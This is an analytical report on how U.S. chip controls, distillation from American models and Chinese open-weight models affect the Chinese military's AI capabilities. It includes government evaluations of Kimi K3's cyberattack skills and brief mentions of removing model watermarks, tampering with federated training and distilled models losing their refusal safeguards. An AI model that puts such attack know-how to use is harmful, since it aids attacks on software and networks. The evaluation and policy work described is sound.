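The controls have at least caused delays. Costello told The New York Times that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which works for the PLA's cyber force, failed to complete some purchases of U.S. chips after the controls and had to re-advertise them in another form. The military lowered some of its technical requirements and took about a year to find new suppliers. Zhu Qichao, a senior colonel who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that U.S. restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree". The year's delay matters, but it came from the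 search for restricted chips, and a laboratory that only wanted to fine-tune a model could have started on older or Chinese chips.

### Huang's argument

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls do little to hold back the PLA. In remarks that McFaul and Bresnick quote, he said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on U.S. chips because of the security risk, and that it doesn't need them. Nvidia earns billions of dollars from sales to China, so it has an obvious interest in this view.

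The purchasing records are evidence against the claim about trust, because units that refused on principle to use American chips would not keep asking for them by name. Huang may be right about combat equipment, where a hidden flaw or a lack of spare parts could be disastrous, but most of the known requests are for servers and research computers, which carry less risk. The demand for domestic hardware does suggest that Chinese officials worry about dependence.

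His claim about need is stronger. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China has millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use", and the estimates above support this for small-scale fine-tuning and ordinary inference. They do not support the argument that another spokesman, John Rizzo, made to The New York Times, that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. Pretraining a frontier model takes chips on that scale, but a few dozen are plenty for adapting a published one.

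Huang has since softened his position. Testifying to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026). In his opening statement, carried in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), he also said that China, like every other global power, wants the most sophisticated AI chips, and that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. China could want the best chips and still manage without them, so that statement weakens his claim about trust more than his claim about need.

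### The argument that slowing Chinese companies slows the PLA

McFaul and Bresnick note that the PLA adopts commercial models as well as buying chips, so they expect controls that slow Chinese companies to slow the PLA too. The requests for DeepSeek are good evidence that the PLA relies on such models. They do not show how much the controls slow the companies, which has to be judged from other evidence about how far Chinese models trail American ones. They also do not show how much a delay would harm the PLA. A unit that wants translations and summaries would lose little by using last year's model, but one that plans cyberattacks would lose more, because a better model may find software flaws that an older one misses.

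McFaul and Bresnick's example of the sixteen H100s also points to a gap in the argument. If "DeepSeek-70B" is the model built on Llama, Meta did the pretraining in the United States, where the controls did not apply. DeepSeek needed its own chips to train R1, which generated the worked solutions for the fine-tuning, so tighter controls might have delayed or weakened the final model. But they could not have stopped DeepSeek from downloading Llama and fine-tuning it with whatever chips it had.

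## Fine-tuning on the outputs of U.S. models

The model that DeepSeek built on Llama learned to reason from solutions written by R1. In this method, called distillation, developers send many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and fine-tune a weaker model, the "student", on its answers. R1 is Chinese, but Chinese companies and military researchers have also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic as teachers. The chip controls do not restrict the text that a model writes, so distillation lets a developer in China benefit from chips that never left the United States.

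### What a teacher model saves

Good examples are often the most expensive part of fine-tuning. A company that wants a model to repair software could pay programmers to write thousands of worked solutions, but a strong teacher model writes them faster and for much less money. A developer can also have the teacher remove errors and duplicates from existing data or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. The developer still needs a capable base model, which can be open-weight, and chips to fine-tune and run the student.

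Engineers also use the word distillation for shrinking a model that they already own. In that case they can train the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, by making this error as small as possible:

error = −Σ (teacher's probability × logarithm of student's probability)

Suppose a large model gives a picture a 70% chance of showing a destroyer, 25% a frigate and 5% a cargo ship. The student's training error is smallest when it gives the same percentages. A student trained only on the label "destroyer" would not learn that frigates look much more like destroyers than cargo ships do. American companies mostly sell answers without these probabilities, so a student of GPT or Claude learns from text alone, as in any other fine-tuning.

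### The Unit 96941 paper

In 2025 You Gang, Liu Wenjie and four colleagues at the PLA's Unit 96941 in Beijing published *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation*, a paper on teaching a small model to summarise computer code. A code summary is a short description, such as "sorts the customer list by date", that saves a programmer from reading the code. ChatGPT writes good summaries, but the researchers noted that using it means sending code to an outside company, which many organisations cannot accept. They therefore trained an open-source model with 350 million weights on sample summaries from GPT-3.5, and reported that the small model's summaries were comparable to GPT-3.5's.

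Reuters reported that the researchers used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code and then trained a domestic model to run entirely inside Chinese military networks (Aaj News, *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). But You Gang and colleagues don't mention military code or military networks in their abstract, and sending secret code to OpenAI would have defeated their purpose. More likely, GPT-3.5 summarised harmless code and the finished model was meant to handle sensitive code on the PLA's own machines. Reuters describes the unit as working in military intelligence and cyber-warfare. Sunny Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, because the PLA gives that force unit numbers beginning with 96.

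The idea also came from the United States. The Chinese paper's abstract follows that of *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), from the University of Notre Dame in Indiana, almost sentence by sentence, including the model's size of 350 million weights. Both papers' main result is that the model did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5 in accuracy, completeness or concision. The Chinese paper may be a replication or little more than an adaptation. The Notre Dame figures are the best guide to what the work involved, though the PLA team may have used different data or a different student model.

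Su and McMillan asked GPT-3.5 for a one-sentence summary of each of 2.15 million pieces of public Java code. Before using the summaries for fine-tuning, they had fifteen programmers compare GPT-3.5's summaries with ones written by the code's own developers. The programmers preferred GPT-3.5's 80% of the time. Su and McMillan then fine-tuned several student models on one workstation graphics card, which has 24 gigabytes of memory and is too slow to fall under the chip controls. They used METEOR, a score from 0 to 100 that also gives credit for similar words, to measure how closely each student's wording matched GPT-3.5's.

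| Student | Weights | Summaries used | Training time | METEOR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam, small | 38 million | 2.15 million | 2 hours | 32.1 |
| Jam, medium | 110 million | 2.15 million | 4 hours | 37.2 |
| Jam, large | 350 million | 2.15 million | 10.5 hours | 44.8 |
| StarCoder | 15.5 billion | 1.25 million | 195 hours | 46.4 |

Jam is a model that Notre Dame researchers had pretrained on 52 million pieces of Java code, and StarCoder is a much larger open model for programming. StarCoder did only slightly better than the large Jam model, so Su and McMillan chose Jam for their final test. A new group of 15 programmers preferred GPT-3.5's summaries 52% of the time and Jam's 46%, with no preference in the other 2%. When five more programmers rated a third of the same code, GPT-3.5's lead grew to 56% against 43%. Jam, fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's outputs, was therefore slightly worse than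 GPT-3.5 but good enough for summarizing code.

Generating the summaries with the teacher model cost very little. In 2024 OpenAI charged $1.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written for one version of GPT-3.5 (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2024, *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought*). If each piece of code has about 200 tokens and each summary 25, the 2.15 million summaries would cost about $750. A programmer who spent two minutes on each would need about 36 working years.

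Distillation therefore saved labour here but hardly any chips. The distilled model has only 350 million weights and can do little besides summarise code, and a Chinese laboratory could pretrain one that size on old hardware. Su and McMillan warn that small models trained to imitate everything ChatGPT does tend to fail on questions unlike their training examples. An open Chinese model could write the same summaries today on the PLA's own servers, with no American company involved.

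### The military research behind the 80 papers

Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents, including Unit 96941's paper. Cheung analysed over 60 of them in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026), published on 30 July, and Reuters found about two dozen more. Cheung concludes that Chinese researchers are deliberately trying to copy the step-by-step reasoning of the best Western models, the ability that costs most to develop.

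The paper by Li, Pu and colleagues is one of his main examples. Four of its authors work at Xidian University and one at a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a force that handles internal security. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 solve sets of school-level problems and show its reasoning. A program then grouped similar problems and picked from each group a typical problem that GPT-3.5 had solved correctly. GPT-3.5 solved all the problems again with these solutions as examples. On one set of addition and subtraction problems, this raised the share of correct answers from 77% to 91%. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned student models with 60 million to 355 million weights on the solutions.

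Cheung reports that this greatly improved the small models' performance, but they were still poor at arithmetic. On four arithmetic tests, the teacher scored between 79% and 98%, while no student scored above 19.4% on any of them. The students did far better on simple puzzles, such as working out whether a coin is heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. Li and colleagues wrote that they had shown even small models can acquire excellent reasoning, but their arithmetic results contradict this. A larger student would probably have learned more.

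The North University of China has close links to the weapons industry. According to Aaj News, its researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write artificial training examples for a program that sorts social-media posts for monitoring and moderation. Three of Cheung's notes are out of order. Judging by the titles, the paper on this work is the one he cites for removing watermarks, which are hidden patterns that can identify the model a text came from or the owner of a model.

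Several of the other projects shrink models their developers already have rather than copying American ones. In 2024 researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video after losing contact with their operators. The Academy of Military Sciences did something similar with a target-recognition model for drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Cheung also describes engineers at a state-owned electronics group who compressed a large surveillance model to fit the processors inside street cameras, and notes that most of the public-security projects drew on Chinese models. This work would continue even if every American company stopped selling access to its models.

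Other papers in the collection study attacks on AI systems. Cheung presents one as an attempt to hide distillation, but it is about federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and a malicious one may try to tamper with it. The paper uses distillation to make the tampering harder to notice, so it is not evidence of copying from U.S. models. The PLA also worries about Chinese models being copied. In January, researchers at its Army Engineering University proposed ways to stop outsiders from copying one through its public answers.

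The number of papers is a poor measure of how much the PLA has learned from American models. In the clear cases, small models were trained for narrow tasks on the outputs of GPT-3.5 or one of Anthropic's cheapest models. Cheung notes that Chinese journals often publish work one to two years after the experiments, so current projects probably train on the outputs of stronger models, and secret projects may be more ambitious.

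### The accusations against Chinese companies

Chinese AI companies work on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million and concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Moonshot sought similar skills, while DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Google and OpenAI reported similar campaigns. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the companies allegedly gained access through resellers and fraudulent accounts.

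In June Anthropic made a larger accusation to U.S. lawmakers, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). It said operators linked to Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. That total is 80% more than the three companies had generated together. Anthropic competes with all four companies and is the source of both counts.

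The February exchanges totaled between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, according to an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that CNAS cites. A third of this would be 12 to 31 times the 4.3 billion tokens of fine-tuning data that DeepSeek reported for R1. That is closer to one order of magnitude than to the "orders of magnitude" CNAS claims. Distilled data on this scale is plentiful for fine-tuning but far too little for pretraining, since the whole amount is only 1% to 3% of the text that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

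The companies could have generated that much text themselves. Each of DeepSeek's H800 chips generated about 93 million tokens a day in early 2025. At that rate, 150 billion to 400 billion tokens would take 39,000 to 103,000 chip-hours, at most 4% of the chip time used to train V3. The text is valuable because a better model wrote it, and a weaker model could not have produced the same answers with any number of chips. Distillation also lets the new model skip some of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which was the compute-heavy part of making R1.

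On 23 April 2026, the White House responded to the first accusations with a memorandum saying that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) noted that the memorandum came as China was narrowing the gap with the United States. The administration promised to share information with AI companies, help them develop better defences and explore ways to hold the offenders accountable. Uren thought these promises feeble. The Alibaba campaign was under way when the White House published the memorandum.

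The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it presents as a match for the best Western models. Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that a senior White House official accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3. Moonshot denied this and said that its own innovations were behind the model. The Chinese government also rejects the accusations, saying that Washington is pursuing AI "hegemonism" and that American companies have used similar methods.

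Outsiders have little evidence to settle the matter. Researchers led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences pressed several Chinese models to say who had made them. Alibaba's Qwen-Max claimed to be Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. Cheung treats these answers as signs of distillation. They may be, but a model could also pick up such statements in ordinary pretraining, because the internet is full of chatbots' answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government had found watermarks from U.S. models in many Chinese ones. Watermarks would be stronger evidence if the government published its tests.

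### How much distillation adds

CNAS calls distillation a significant strategic threat and argues that policymakers have enough evidence to act, but acknowledges that nobody has measured how much Chinese models gain from it. A proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at today's scale. Outsiders also lack the base models and the data to run it. Comparing finished models doesn't help much, because more than one explanation fits the results. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, which might be due to distillation or to companies concentrating on the skills that customers pay for.

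CNAS therefore relies partly on the companies' behaviour as evidence, arguing that they would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation did not help them. Their behaviour shows that they expect some benefit, but it need not be large. Uren reports that Chinese users can buy access to Claude for as much as 70% to 90% below the official price, and at such prices even a small improvement could justify millions of exchanges. CNAS's point that few companies in China sell expert-written training data is more persuasive, because a developer who cannot buy good examples has a stronger reason to take them from a teacher model.

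Smaller experiments do find gains. Epoch AI tested distilled models that anyone can download and found that distillation meaningfully improved their scores on specific tests, according to CNAS. DeepSeek ran a more controlled comparison when it developed R1. It took an open Qwen model with 32 billion weights, trained one copy with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on R1's solutions. The first copy scored 47.0% on the AIME mathematics competition and the second 72.6%. Because R1 is a Chinese model, the result doesn't measure how much American models have contributed. It does suggest that, for skills with checkable answers, fine-tuning on a strong model's solutions can improve a model more than extensive reinforcement learning alone.

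The same method did much less for the tiny student models that Li and colleagues trained on arithmetic. The benefit depends on the student's size, the quality of its pretraining and the skill being taught. Trevor Koverko, who co-founded the AI data company Sapien, told Reuters that distillation transfers selected abilities into a cheaper system that its owner controls, but does not make the owner independent of frontier AI. His company sells training data, so he has some commercial interest in this view, but the experiments support it.

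These limits matter less to the PLA than to a company trying to overtake OpenAI, because a military unit may need only a few selected abilities and does not have to distil anything itself. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's skills into its own model, other developers can distil them from there. If the first developer's model has public weights, a PLA laboratory can fine-tune it. Just Security warns that the original model's safeguards may not transfer with its skills, so the new model might answer questions that the original would refuse.

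Chips still limit how much a company can gain from distillation. Distilling a stronger model can help a company catch up faster, but it needs its own research and computing power to get ahead. For that reason CNAS, which wants tougher action against distillation, also wants Washington to keep strengthening the chip controls. The gap between the best Chinese and American models has averaged about seven months since 2023, according to Just Security. Distillation may have kept that gap from widening, though nobody can say by how much.

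### H.R. 8283 and the limits of the law

Distilling an American model from China does not break the chip controls. According to CNAS, BIS does not treat a model's answers, or access to a model over the internet, as items it can control. Using fraudulent accounts may break U.S. laws on fraud and computer access, and distillation usually breaks the companies' terms of use. Han Shuo, a legal scholar at Xiangtan University, argues that those terms are practically unenforceable, because copyright protects expression and distillation copies what a model can do. Han wants China to let its developers distil foreign models for a fixed fee, whether or not the owners agree.

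The main proposal in Congress is Republican representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. It would direct the government to identify entities in China and Russia that improperly copy American models, and to consider putting them on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or imposing financial sanctions (The Straits Times, *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026, but it was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. A separate bill of 22 October, which went to a House committee, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry on voluntary defences against distillation (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With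 AI Cyber Defense Standards*).

H.R. 8283 would probably work better against companies than against military laboratories. Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and does business in the United States, so sanctions could hurt it. But the administration has been reluctant to use the powers it already has. In June it held off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, according to Uren. A PLA unit has no American business to lose, and a project that needs $750 worth of answers is very hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

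## Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4: open models pretrained in China under the controls

A PLA laboratory would still have strong models to fine-tune if every American developer stopped publishing weights. In 2024 ChatBIT was built on LLaMA-13B, and several other Chinese military projects also started from Llama. By the summer of 2026, the most capable open-weight models came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). But these companies pretrained their models while the chip controls were in force, so the controls can hold back this new supply, which they could never do with Llama.

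### The Chinese open models of 2026

| Model | Developer | Release | Weights | Developer's training chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 (preview) | near or above 1 trillion | Nvidia and Chinese chips |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | probably about 750 billion | Nvidia and Chinese chips |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026; weights on 27 July | 2.8 trillion | mostly rented Nvidia chips outside China |

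The figure for K3 comes from Moonshot AI's own description, *Kimi K3*. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 and uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that DeepSeek's largest model has close to or more than one trillion weights, but no more than two trillion. The size of GLM-5.2 is an inference. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai built GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and GLM-5.2 is probably that model or one of the same size.

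The last column describes each company's general practice, so the cluster used for a particular model may differ. It relies on an interview with Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Triolo said Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia and domestic hardware.

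American companies now depend on Chinese base models too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another committee, found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the U.S. economy and that no American open model matched them on both price and performance.

Commercial motives explain much of this supply. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but changed course after R1 made DeepSeek famous, a Z.ai product director said in an interview cited in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). The director added that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's closed service. ByteDance, by contrast, keeps its Doubao models closed.

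### The argument from base models

Defenders of the controls have a good reply to the argument that fine-tuning defeats them. A fine-tuned model gets its general ability from its base model. Meta pretrained Llama in the United States with as many chips as it could buy, while Chinese companies pretrained K3 and GLM-5.2 with chips that the controls make scarce. If the shortage makes Chinese base models worse or later, every model that the PLA fine-tunes from them will be worse or later too.

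The reply holds only if Chinese models trail American ones, chips cause much of the lag, and the lag hurts the PLA. Even then, the controls could set the PLA back only so far, because military laboratories could return to the best American open models if Chinese models fell behind them.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a U.S. government office that tests AI models, has made the most careful measurements. It is not neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. But it publishes its method and chose its tests before seeing the results.

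CAISI (2026) gives each model one number for ability and each test question one number for difficulty, and finds the numbers that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

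To turn the score into months, CAISI looked for an American model with similar ability. V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only about two months old. The choice of tests explains most of this disagreement:

| Test (% correct) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 97 | 99 | 100 |
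| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 74 | 75 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46 | – | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 44 | 42 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 | 39 | 71 |

The Chinese models nearly match GPT-5.5 on the well-known tests in the first three rows but fall far behind on the others. Developers can prepare a model for such tests, and the questions may also have ended up in the training data. Two of the harder tests are not public, so they are a better guide for a laboratory that wants to adapt a model to military work, which will not resemble the well-known tests.

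In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability resembled that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. Other evaluators have reached similar figures:

| Chinese model | Field | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | overall | 8 months | CAISI |
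| GLM-5.2 (June) | overall | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | cyberattack skills | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | overall | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open Chinese models (September) | overall | about 4 months | Mozilla |

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models, so by its tests the lag in cyber skills had shrunk. Mozilla's figure, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, is the most favourable to China.

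There is no comparable figure in months for Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyberattack skills. The two institutes asked K3 to build an attack for each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run any code it liked on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

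The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the most reliable American models completed it six or seven times. The simulated network had no defenders, so K3's one success is evidence only about small, weakly protected systems.

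Newer rankings suggest that the lag has since grown. K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November the best Chinese model on the index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). K3 had scored 60 in August, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests between then and November, so the lower score does not mean that Moonshot's models got worse. The 18-point gap with Claude is meaningful because both models were scored on the new tests. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could reach nine months.

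A lag in months also understates the gap in ability when progress is fast. GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of a model from February, but in April two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. A four-month lag that includes such a jump leaves a much wider gap than four months of slow progress would.

### "Whack-a-Chip" and the H20

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese companies can make up for worse chips with better software. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), from the Berkeley laboratory that built the Zhousidun detector, made this case in *Whack-a-Chip*. Their main example was Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024. They described it as the largest open mixture-of-experts language model at the time, and it matched the best open models on several tests. According to Tencent's notes, the company trained it on the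 H20, a chip that Nvidia could then sell to China without a licence.

Gupta and colleagues read Tencent's published training code to see how the company had done it. The code splits the weights, the gradients and the running averages among many chips, so no chip has to hold the whole model. It stores numbers at 16 bits instead of 32, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast. It also lets chips exchange data without passing it through the computer's main processor. The mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation needed for each token, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.

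The code also narrows down which chip Tencent used. One software library works only with Nvidia chips, the number format needs a chip from 2020 or later, and the direct links need a chip made for data centres. The H20 meets all three conditions, but so do the restricted A100 and H100. So the evidence for the H20 in particular is Tencent's own statement, and a company that might face U.S. penalties has good reason to name a legal chip. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent had used A100s for an image generator a few months earlier.

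Even if Tencent did use only H20s, the case does not show the "futility" in the paper's subtitle. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but the H20 calculates at only about a seventh of the H100's speed. Tencent would have needed several times as many H20s to pretrain a model in the same time, so the controls made the model more expensive without preventing it. American developers also use all of these software techniques, on more and better chips.

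### How much of the lag comes from chips

Chinese founders have since said they are short of computing power. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of the computing power of the United States, which puts it two years behind. Tang Jie, who co-founded Z.ai, said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all. Both have reasons to stress the shortage, because their companies need investors to pay for chips and can blame their weaker models on a lack of chips.

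Chip quality explains most of the difference between Liang's 5% and the estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that China would have about a third as many AI chips as the United States by the end of 2025. Liang said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. If all of China's chips were that weak, a third of the American number would provide about 8% of American computing power. Some are Nvidia chips, so the true share is probably higher.

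China is two years behind in chips, but its best models trail by only about six to eight months, so computing power alone does not decide how good a model is. Efficient designs and published research surely help, and so does distillation, though Moonshot denies using it for K3. The comparison suggests that the lag would be shorter if Chinese companies had more chips, but not by how much.

Money is another cause, and it is hard to separate from access to chips. Cheung and Wang put AI spending in 2025 at $350 billion or more for America's four biggest technology companies, and at less than $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts combined. Chinese companies may spend less because they have less money, or because they can't buy the chips they want. Lower spending limits the size of their training runs. According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, which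 is six times as much as DeepSeek-V3 took but a fifth of 10^26, a threshold that no released Chinese model is thought to have crossed.

The U.S. rule of November 2026 on remote access may provide the best evidence so far of the controls' effect. Moonshot rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas providers, so the controls did not fully apply to the chips it used for K3. According to The Business Times, the company expects that its major releases, which have come about every six months, could be 12 months or more apart if it loses all access to overseas computing. A person with knowledge of the company estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027, about six months behind the usual schedule. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If American companies keep their pace, a six-month delay would roughly double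 how far Moonshot's newest base model trails theirs just before K4 is released.

That forecast may be too pessimistic. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and BIS will judge their requests case by case. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

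Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion weights, in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Chip restrictions also contributed to the delay and could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation affect post-training and so slow smaller updates first, while limits on computing power mainly affect the pretraining of flagship models.

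Chinese developers can also put off new pretraining for a while. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to SemiAnalysis, a research company that studies AI hardware, so all of its gains came from later training. It can therefore take a year or more for a shortage of pretraining chips to affect the models that customers or the PLA can use.

### Training on Huawei chips

Huawei's Ascend processors are China's main hope of escaping the controls. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been building training systems on them with Huawei, and DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming tools to Huawei's. Liang says Chinese products are quickly reducing the advantage those tools have given Nvidia, but that Huawei cannot make enough chips.

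Huawei's chips are still far behind Nvidia's. The forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second at 4-bit precision, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 35 × 10^15 to 50 × 10^15, roughly 18 to 25 times as many. The gap is smaller in memory, where the Ascend has half the Rubin's capacity and about a fifth of its speed, so Huawei's chips are more competitive at running models than at pretraining them.

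Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term. He also thinks the move to domestic chips could make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later, so controls that hold back the PLA's base models now may be less effective in the 2030s.

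### Whether six to eight months matters to the PLA

The lag behind American models hardly matters for ship detectors and office assistants. A 2026 CNAS report, *Red Lines*, put Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind American ones but judged that the leading ones could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. It based this judgment partly on Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, which are older than K3 and GLM-5.2. According to CNAS, the PLA has not deployed such models widely because they use too much energy and respond too slowly. Those are problems with hardware in the field that a newer base model would not solve.

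Cyberattack is the clearest exception. An attack built from a known flaw either works or fails, and K3 failed to build a working one for any of the 41 flaws. A fine-tuned K3 might do better, but a laboratory would have to supply the missing skill through reinforcement learning or by distilling a stronger model. Defenders with newer models can also find and repair flaws before an attacker with an older model discovers them, but only if they install the repairs promptly, which many organisations do not. An older model is therefore still good enough to attack many targets. Hackers have already used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike cited by Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson.

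The PLA's procurement delays add to the lag. Its suppliers often have three to six months to deliver a system. If a unit had ordered one based on V4 Pro in May 2026 and received it in November, the model would have been about 14 months behind the frontier on delivery. The U.S. military also takes time to adopt new models, so the gap between the two militaries may be smaller or larger than the gap between their countries' best models.

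Nobody has defined how large a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington who wanted stricter controls, and none seemed to have a clear answer (Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). The controls probably delay the PLA's general-purpose assistants by some months, but without that definition it is unclear whether the delay justifies them.

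### The hardware that trillion-weight models need

Better base models have also become much larger, which makes them harder to adapt. ChatBIT's base model takes up 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and fits on a gaming card. Kimi K3 takes up:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3's weights alone fill eighteen of them. Moonshot publishes the weights in a 4-bit format, and shrinking them further would probably reduce quality. Servers hold eight chips each, so a laboratory would have to buy three servers, or 24 chips, which would leave 520 gigabytes free for the rest of the work. A single server with eight H200s, which Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics thought enough to adapt a leading Chinese open model for military use, has 1,128 gigabytes and could not hold K3's weights.

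The memory matters more than the calculation. If a laboratory fine-tuned K3 with QLoRA on the same 100,000 examples that the earlier sum for a 70-billion-weight model assumed, and went through them three times, the job would take:

6 × 104 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations

That is only about one and a half times as much as the smaller model needed, because K3 doesn't use most of its weights for any one token. Twenty-four H100s running at 20% to 50% of their top speed would finish in about 4 to 11 hours. Adjusting every weight would be much harder, because at 12 bytes per weight K3 needs 33.6 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 420 H100s.

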